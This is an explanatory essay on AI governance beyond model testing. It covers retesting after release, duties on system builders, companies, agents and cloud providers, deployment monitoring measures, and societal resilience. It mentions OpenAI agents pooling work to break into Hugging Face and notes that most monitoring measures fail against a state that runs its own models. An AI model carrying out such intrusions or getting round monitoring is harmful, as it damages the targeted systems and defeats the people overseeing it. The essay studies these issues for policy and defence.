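OpenAI uses a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under a Californian law and as the public summary of its approach under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. In it, OpenAI repeats that tests give only a lower bound and promises "appropriate safety margins". For example, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, which could include a much better scaffold.

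OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on legal compute thresholds, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only models defined in Californian and EU law. A dangerous agent built on a small model could therefore fall under OpenAI's voluntary rules but not its legal ones.

Google DeepMind's framework also included a safety buffer in 2024, according to Barnett and Thiergart. Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, write that the company and Anthropic are both investing in forecasting later improvements. Such forecasts are most promising for inference gains, which often follow a regular curve, and much harder for asset gains, since even their present size is unknown.

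### Retesting after release

Developers could also keep testing a model after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, research papers, code-sharing sites and social media, and repeat their safety tests when somebody finds a better technique. A public result such as Poetiq's scaffold for visual puzzles could prompt a new test.

The EU's Code of Practice already requires monitoring after release. Anthropic's policy requires its reports to cover all its publicly deployed models, including older ones, but does not explicitly require the company to rerun every test with the latest scaffolds. Ansari compares monitoring after release with drug safety, where regulators collect reports of side effects from medicines as people use them.

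Frequent retesting can lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic found that a three-month deadline made its teams rush, and it extended the interval to six months. A developer could avoid this by running a few quick tests often and the full set only when those show a large change. Private scaffolds are a more serious problem because they never appear on a leaderboard. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign from the attackers' use of Claude, so developers also need to monitor use.

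Retesting is worthwhile only if the developer can act on the result. A developer can strengthen a closed model's safeguards or restrict access to it, but can do little more than warn people about an open-weight model.

### Duties on system builders and whole companies

System governance would place duties on companies whose products are much more capable than the models inside them. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant or general-purpose agent built by a company other than the model's developer. That company could test the complete system and add safeguards, much as model developers do now. Existing laws, including those on product liability and data protection, already impose some duties. The model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests covered.

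Most AI products add nothing dangerous, and there are far too many for a regulator to examine. Goemans and colleagues suggest concentrating on systems designed for critical areas such as cybersecurity, coding and AI research. Providers would still have to test these systems to learn whether any were unusually capable. A short standard test could be a first filter, as training compute is for models. Ansari reports a more cautious proposal by Williams and colleagues to start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before directly regulating the companies that build on their models.

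Entity governance would regulate the company instead of each product. Goemans and colleagues take the idea from a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-based regulation in frontier AI governance*. A company might need a safety committee, protected ways for staff to report problems, and an extra review before it releases a new scaffold or lets a model reason for much longer. Stricter versions would require the company to register with the government or get permission to operate.

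Rules that apply to the company have the advantage of covering everything it combines under one set of duties. If a company connects three models that are each below the compute threshold, a rule for individual models may miss the result, but the company's own review process should catch it. Anthropic's policy contains voluntary measures of this type, including an officer responsible for the policy, anonymous reporting by staff and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its procedures.

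That review checks the company's procedures, not whether its judgements about risk were right. This illustrates a common criticism of entity governance, that companies may complete the paperwork without becoming safer. Licences may also favour large companies that can afford them, and none of these duties applies to a loose group of volunteers. Goemans and colleagues accept these criticisms and regard entity governance as a foundation that needs more specific rules added to it.

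### Duties on agents

Agent governance concerns what people allow agents to do and how agents interact. Developers and operators could limit which systems an agent can access, give each agent an identifier that links it to whoever is responsible for it, and set common rules for communication between agents. Evaluators could also test groups of agents together.

Testing many agents together could catch gains that tests of a single agent miss, such as the pooled work of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Such a test might have given a warning of that attack, and limits on communication might have made it harder. Identifiers alone would not have prevented it.

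People who want to do harm have no reason to give their agents identifiers. Banks, shops and online services could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but this would do little to stop an agent that breaks into their systems. Agent governance therefore seems better suited to accidents and careless use than to deliberate attacks.

### Duties on cloud providers

Few people own enough hardware to run the largest models, so most rent it from a cloud provider or pay to use a model hosted by one. Goemans and colleagues consider three duties for providers that could help catch dangerous inference gains: verifying customers' identities, automatically checking some requests for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual amounts of computing.

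A large computing bill is a weak warning sign by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on a simulated network cost $50, which would not stand out among the bills of a cloud provider's customers. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that dangerous tasks will keep needing an exceptional amount of computing, and they recommend combining several signals.

Suppose ten of a provider's million customers are misusing its service. A content check that wrongly flags 1% of customers would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If the provider investigates only customers whom a computing check with the same error rate also flags, about 100 false alarms would remain. This assumes the two checks' errors are unrelated, but a security company searching for software flaws could easily trigger both. Under the proposal, the provider would therefore not inspect customers whose verified work explains their activity.

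Privacy is the main objection. Reading customers' requests could breach contracts and data protection law, and critics have argued that even identity checks conflict with privacy rules. Goemans and colleagues suggest keeping and inspecting records only after a precise warning of specific misuse. Doing this for customers who rent hardware and run their own models would require better methods for analysing data while it remains encrypted or isolated. Goemans and colleagues concede that nobody has studied in depth whether monitoring on this scale is legal or affordable.

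### Whether to act now

Critics could reply to all these proposals that the base model still limits what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used leading or nearly leading models. They answer that the number of people who can do something dangerous may grow even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models.

Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits came almost entirely from the model itself, so testing new models remains essential. But GPT-OSS-20B found a real flaw when AISLE's scanner supplied the search method, and anyone can download both that model and the scanner.

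The other objection is that these measures are premature and would spread governments' limited resources over an inefficient patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues respond that waiting until tests of models have clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. This is a good argument for preparing, but it does not justify every measure equally. Larger test budgets and regular retesting need no new institutions and would be useful even if non-model gains were small. Large-scale monitoring of cloud customers would be costly and intrusive, so it needs stronger evidence that it works.

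### Twenty measures for models in use

The technology for many of these duties already exists. In a September 2026 review, Ansari rated 20 measures that a company or government could apply when people use a model. They include counting tokens, tracing requests to an account, filtering answers, limiting how fast a customer can use a model and shutting down access. Fifteen have a technical basis in commercial products from at least one major provider. Two more could be ready in two to three years, two need much longer research, and one is speculative.

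A technical basis is not a complete safeguard. Providers built many of these features for billing or ordinary security, and outsiders often cannot verify the records they produce. Ansari therefore also judged how well each measure would work against different adversaries. A user sends requests to a model, while a deployer runs the model and provides access to it:

| Adversary's resources | Measures adequate against a user | Measures adequate against a deployer |
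|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Against a state that runs models itself, Ansari rates three measures as partly effective and 17 as inadequate. Nearly all the measures depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and a hostile state would not cooperate.

The ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the measures were and agreed exactly on five. The overall pattern is still plausible because most of the products exist to control customers.

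Ansari also considers who could impose the measures. A national regulator could directly require companies in its territory to adopt seven of them, including identity checks and rate limits. International agreements would suit verification better, because several countries could set up a shared body to check technical evidence. Ansari rates voluntary agreements among companies as the weakest option, since they bind only the companies that join. The closest precedent may be monitoring bank transfers for money laundering, a system that now covers more than 200 jurisdictions but took about 30 years to build.

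### Open-weight models on private computers

Most of these duties have little effect when someone runs an open-weight model privately, because no provider counts the tokens, checks the requests or can suspend the account. The original developer could still have tested the model thoroughly before release, and a company that sells a scaffold for it could have its own duties, but neither can control what a person later does with the copies. Ansari suggests that governments would have to focus on the hardware that runs such models, which would be far harder for ordinary computers than for large computing centres.

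The alternative, which Goemans and colleagues call societal resilience, is to make attacks less likely to succeed whatever system the attacker uses. Defenders don't need to predict which model, scaffold or private data an attacker will combine, so this approach also covers asset gains that no developer can test. If a defence stops 90% of attempts at one necessary stage, the overall chance of success falls to a tenth, as long as the attacker cannot avoid that stage or keep trying.

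In cybersecurity, one such defence is to repair software faster. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws first. But a repair protects only the computers that have it installed. If the number of vulnerable computers halves every 30 days, about 6% are still exposed after four months, compared with about 40% if it halves every 90 days.

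Defences against biological threats can target the step where a design becomes physical material. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Goemans and colleagues note that the 2025 US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. This requirement does not cover researchers without federal funding, so wider protection would need a rule for the suppliers themselves.

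AISI has started a societal resilience programme that studies how people use AI in practice and what could go wrong, such as agents destabilising financial markets. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also include resilience work. Anthropic plans to advise policymakers on detecting and responding early to the most worrying biological threats, and OpenAI lists better cyber defence and pandemic preparedness among its responses to dangerous capabilities.

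Resilience also has weaknesses. Some equipment is difficult to update, and defences against a new pathogen may take years to build. The cost falls largely on hospitals, small businesses and volunteers who maintain free software, few of whom profit from the AI systems that create the risk. AI companies could pay part of it. Anthropic, for example, promised free use of Mythos Preview to organisations that repair important software.
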